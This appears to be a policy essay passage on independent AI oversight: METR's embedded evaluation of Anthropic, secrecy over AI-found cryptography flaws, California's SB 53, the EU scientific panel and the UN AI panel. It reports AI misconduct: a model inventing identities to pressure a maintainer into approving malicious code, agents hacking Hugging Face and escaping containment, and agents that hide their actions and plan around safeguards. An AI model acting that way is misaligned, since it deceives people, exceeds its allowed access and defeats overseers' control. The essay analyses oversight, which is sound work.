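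The November assessment is better evidence of independence than any policy. METR said publicly that Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence, and that its August wording had been less informative than it should have been. People who wanted only to please their hosts would probably have left both points out. But Anthropic had an interest in publicising rapid progress, because Amodei was already citing it in his argument for slowing the whole industry, and METR's main finding supported him. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic should delay a model while its competitors went ahead.

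Gyges reported that METR had about 35 employees and thought few of them worked directly on evaluations. METR's website now lists more than two dozen technical staff, so he may have underestimated how many do. But Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR needed half a person-year to investigate one question there, even with the company's cooperation, and its six embedded staff cannot follow everything that happens between investigations.

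His point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic has already shown on a small scale how a company could restrict access, when it dropped the check on its computing power but not the whole assessment. JASON nearly closed in 2019 after one Pentagon official declined to renew its contract, even though it had other customers. METR has no comparable group of customers inside Anthropic that might rescue it.

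METR could at least take its general concerns elsewhere. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on September 30 about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is also the subject of a United Nations brief. If Anthropic dismissed METR, senators would probably ask why. This gives METR some of the protection that Garwin and his colleagues had in 1970, but its confidentiality agreements would limit what it could tell the senators.

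Gyges may also be holding METR to a standard it did not set for itself. METR described its June work on OpenAI's model as useful practice for a more formal system and warned readers not to rely on it as oversight. Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Gyges is right that this comparison implied more authority than the evaluators had.

### Where state secrecy comes in

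Companies redact findings mainly to protect their business and to keep dangerous details from people who might misuse them. Governments may also want secrecy when the findings affect national security, and they already test AI models themselves.

Such testing is sometimes disclosed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also works with METR, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that the model had invented identities during the test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

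Evaluations of nuclear risk have to be less open. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees nuclear warheads and kept JASON running in 2019, has worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A detailed list of the questions a model answered correctly might itself be dangerous, so the public has to largely trust the agency and the company. An outside evaluator would need a security clearance to check the results, and the government could withdraw it from a critic, as it did with Oppenheimer.

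In December 2026 the conflict extended to the companies' own discoveries. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments, and the companies had told the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted a small team to coordinate with it on any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

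The NSA had a reason to ask rather than order, because the American government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception. The companies responded on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

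Evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to check that last assurance if they were allowed to see the findings. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could then say whether its conclusion depended on redacted evidence. But if only a small team working with the NSA could see the research, METR might never know what was missing. Its right to disclose redactions comes from an agreement with a company, so it would be little help if the government had lawfully classified the material.

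Secrecy is easier to justify for methods of breaking codes than for the pace of Anthropic's research, because a published method can be used at once, while replacing the code everywhere may take years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody could count on such discoveries staying within one country or a few companies. A halt in publication can also reveal a discovery, as it did when papers on fission stopped appearing during the Second World War.

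An intelligence agency could also reasonably worry about an evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Officials who wanted to keep every outsider away from the cryptography findings could cite both incidents, though neither would justify doing so.

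## Public panels on AI in California, the European Union and the United Nations

METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A public body can give its own panel a mandate that no company can end, and perhaps a way to obtain evidence that a company would rather withhold. California, the European Union and the United Nations have each set up a panel on AI since 2024. California's panel had no formal powers, but it is the only one of the three whose advice has been followed by a law.

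### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. On the day of the veto he announced that he had asked outside experts to help the state develop safeguards.

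Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. He could have guessed Li's views, because she had argued publicly against SB 1047 that August and had founded an AI company backed by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which also opposed the bill.

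The group's advice was tougher than that background suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles based on the idea of "trust but verify". The group declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but wrote that lawmakers should consider predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that had already happened. This was closer to the case for SB 1047 than to the case against it. The group published a draft in March 2025 and, after taking comments, finished the report on June 17. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had supported the vetoed bill, reviewed the draft.

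Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the law with the working group's main recommendations.

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish more about their safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
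| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns |
| Someone should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluators should test models, with legal protection for doing so | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any, and evaluators get no new protection |
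| Companies should disclose more about their training data and their products' effects | No general duty to do either |
| Thresholds should fit the law's purpose and change over time | The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department must suggest updates |

The law's biggest omission is independent checking. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about serious risks. But without an outside audit, officials would probably learn that a statement was false only from a whistleblower or after something had gone wrong. The law also left out two of SB 1047's main provisions: the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the state's power to sue over harm the model caused.

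### Who shaped the California law

SB 53 does well on the four-step test of influence. Newsom had rejected one set of rules and said he wanted a better one, and the experts published their advice. When Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations. The law's opening findings name the group, and Newsom's office presented the law as building on the report.

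However, most of the ideas were older than the working group. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Bommasani and colleagues noted that New York and Illinois were considering bills that would make companies publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. New York's legislature passed its bill a few days before the California report came out.

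Both politicians also had reasons to exaggerate the group's importance. Wiener gained by citing its advice because a governor would find it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested. Newsom needed to explain why he was signing a bill on the same subject and by the same author as one he had vetoed. Primack and von Hippel had long before observed that officials use panels to postpone decisions and to justify reversals, and Newsom may have done both with this group.

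The audit requirement is more informative because expert advice and politics conflicted over it. The group had called for outside evaluation, and Wiener's July text would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the bill the legislature passed in September did not include them. The working group probably made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill and helped to focus it on disclosure. Wiener supplied most of the content, and how much of the group's advice survived depended on bargaining.

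### How the European Union chose its experts

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act of 2024, when it created its panel. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The panel's job is to help the office do this, so its members have a formal role in enforcement, which the Californians lacked.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Commission advertises for candidates and appoints up to 60 of them for renewable two-year terms. It must appoint at least one expert from each EU country if anyone qualified applies, and may appoint no more than three from any country. Four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission filled all 60 places on June 1, 2026,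 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

No member may work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The same rule would have kept the cloud-computing executives off the American AI commission. Members must publicly declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. The European Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules, but the regulation gives it no general power to remove someone whose advice it dislikes, as American presidents can with their science council.

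The rule is harder to apply to people who test models for a living. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI admitted as an embedded assessor in November. The regulation does not specify what happens when an expert's organisation, rather than the expert, has an agreement with a developer, so the Commission has to judge whether the connection matters. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of some of the few outsiders who have examined frontier models closely.

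Most members of the EU panel work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel includes Bengio, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, who all reviewed the Californian draft. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. If these panels agree about a risk, it may be partly because they consulted the same people.

The panel's weakest point is its dependence on the office it advises. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, and the Commission chooses which members work on each task. The Commission pays members only for work the office has requested, so those who prepare a warning on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it.

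### The power to send a qualified alert

The panel's distinctive power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the act's definition of systemic risk. Meeting that definition brings stricter duties, and the act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

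An alert goes through several steps:

1. Members write up the facts and their reasons, and identify a contact at the company.
2. A majority of the panel approves the alert, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, though the clock does not start until the office has all the information it wants.
4. The office either begins formal measures or closes the alert.

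Those measures include demanding documents, evaluating the model, and requiring the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. This would give outside experts a legal right of access, so they would not depend on a company's invitation.

But the Commission can demand documents or investigate a model without an alert. An alert mainly adds pressure, because the office has to make a decision by a deadline after a majority of its own experts have told it in writing that something may be wrong. The reactor committee's letters put similar pressure on regulators, who found them hard to ignore because the public could read them. But the EU's rules do not mention publishing alerts, although they require the panel to publish its opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal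 trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. They also do not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert.

The panel may also struggle to collect evidence for an alert. A member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but only with the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and it must take trade secrets into account. If the company hands over documents, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read them. Members could therefore vote on an alert that relies on documents most of them have never seen.

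By early December 2026 no alert had become public.

### The panel's first months

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, news broke that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so 60 outside experts were a substantial addition.

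The Commission first used its new powers within weeks of the incidents, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By October 9 it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The panel held a special meeting that day with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and discussed loss of control, whether people could still monitor what models were doing, and AI that improves itself.

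After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. In November the Commission asked for more details, including about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

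The panel therefore has a small but documented influence. The Commission had already started questioning the companies, but the panel affected what it asked. The question about monitoring may have come from the panel, which discussed the subject on October 9, but the Commission could equally have put monitoring on the agenda because it was already planning to ask about it. The published accounts do not show which questions came from the experts.

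The panel met in person for the first time on November 23, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited suggestions for future topics. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. After almost six months, the experts were still planning much of their work. That is normal for a new committee but slow compared with the companies they were studying.

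The Commission was assessing the companies' answers in early December and, depending on them, could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. The act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so OpenAI might argue that an internal test falls outside it. The panel's scientists can explain how the agents got out, but lawyers and perhaps judges will have to decide whether the act applies.

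In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use the full range of penalties. They pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. California's working group had also wanted its state's law to provide for such verification.

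### The United Nations panel and its September brief

The UN panel serves a much wider audience. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from a shortlist by Secretary-General António Guterres. He said the panel would allow every country to take part in discussions of AI "on an equal footing", whatever its technical capacity (Euronews (2026)). Most governments cannot afford their own evaluators, so a reliable public summary could be more useful to them than to the United States or China.

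The panel writes yearly reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and briefs on urgent subjects. Its reports can inform policy but not prescribe it. It mainly synthesises existing research, and it cannot require a company to hand over documents, answer questions or submit a model for testing. It published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

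The first brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, came out on September 21, while world leaders were meeting in New York. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. The panel defined loss of control as occurring when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long warned that this could happen if an AI had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In his view, the incident combined all three in a real system rather than a laboratory, and was not an isolated case of an AI with a harmful goal.

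The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards lagged behind what models could do. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security might not be enough against such agents, because a capable one could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to be reassured by the uncertainty. It suggested that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offered useful practices, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

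The lesson about cybersecurity is easier to establish. An investigator can examine the weaknesses an agent used to work out how it escaped. It is harder to determine whether training gave the agent its own goals, and the best evidence would be in OpenAI's training records and internal logs. Embedded evaluators might see some of that material, but the panel had no right to demand it.

There is little sign so far that the brief changed a decision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the EU had backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen defended international rules by pointing to the summer's incidents themselves. In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, reportedly because Democrats had won both houses of the US Congress.

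OpenAI agreed to admit four embedded assessors in November, which fits the panel's support for independent scrutiny. But Anthropic had already brought in METR, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to match its rival. The brief fails the fourth step of the test in each case, because the decisions agree with the advice but no document connects the two.

### Company posts and funders

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The EU's rules would bar anyone who worked for an AI developer. When governments negotiated the UN panel's creation, they widely agreed that it needed protection from such companies. However, the four members cannot outvote the other 36, and people from industry may know things that nobody has published.

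The money raised other doubts. In July researchers at Umeå University in Sweden examined the preliminary report's account of the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that it named the funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth came from the technology industry. It did not say how much each had given or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. They wrote that this was not evidence of capture, but that readers needed the details to rule it out. (Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.)

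They also questioned the panel's evidence. The report warned that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. A panel that cannot require developers to provide evidence will often face this problem. It could at least mark which findings depend on a company's own figures, as METR marked where Anthropic had removed evidence.

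Four days after the September brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Before the panel began work, a UN official had told reporters that it would deal with private laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, as the General Assembly's resolution required (Citizen Portal). The UN has also said that its officials do not direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings, which addresses concerns about UN interference but not about the members' own connections.

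Critics suspect that panel members with ties to AI companies would go easy on them. The brief is evidence against this, since it strongly criticized how companies train and secure their models. Critics also suspect that the panel gives too much weight to catastrophic risk. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophe, which some of the panel's most prominent members study, and said much less about the everyday harms of existing systems. A severe brief about loss of control doesn't rebut this second suspicion, and donors who funded both AI companies and research on AI risk might have welcomed it.

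The Umeå researchers did not doubt the members' integrity, but they asked the panel to explain how it chose its subjects and to publish its members' disagreements, which the preliminary report had acknowledged only by saying that "no member endorses every point". The researchers also feared that by dismissing existing laws as unfit for frontier models, the panel might encourage governments to act at their own discretion. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had used an export-control order to make Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, then reversed the decision 18 days later.

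### Speed, government approval and review

The obvious model for the UN panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help choose the questions the climate panel examines, review its drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. A full cycle takes six or seven years, so an assessment that began with the Hugging Face incident would finish in 2032 or 2033, long after companies had stopped using the models involved.

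The AI panel was able to publish its brief about two months after the incident partly because it accepted less review. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version. An early warning can be useful even if later work corrects parts of it. But when later work corrected the test ban experts' first estimates of how well they could detect underground explosions, opponents of the ban used the correction against the whole project. A mistake in a UN brief could have a similar effect.

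Developing countries wanted a formal role in guiding the AI panel and more say over who sat on it, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Governments settled on a vague resolution that left open how the panel would make its rules. A plenary of member states decides the climate panel's policies on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The AI panel has no such body. This makes it quicker and freer, but also helps explain why critics were still asking in July how it handled members' interests and disagreements.

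Line-by-line approval by governments can weaken a summary, and the politics of climate change have made such approval increasingly difficult. But a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily reject the findings later. No government approved the September brief, so none has to defend it. This matters most for the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, where President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax" and his administration opposes international regulation.
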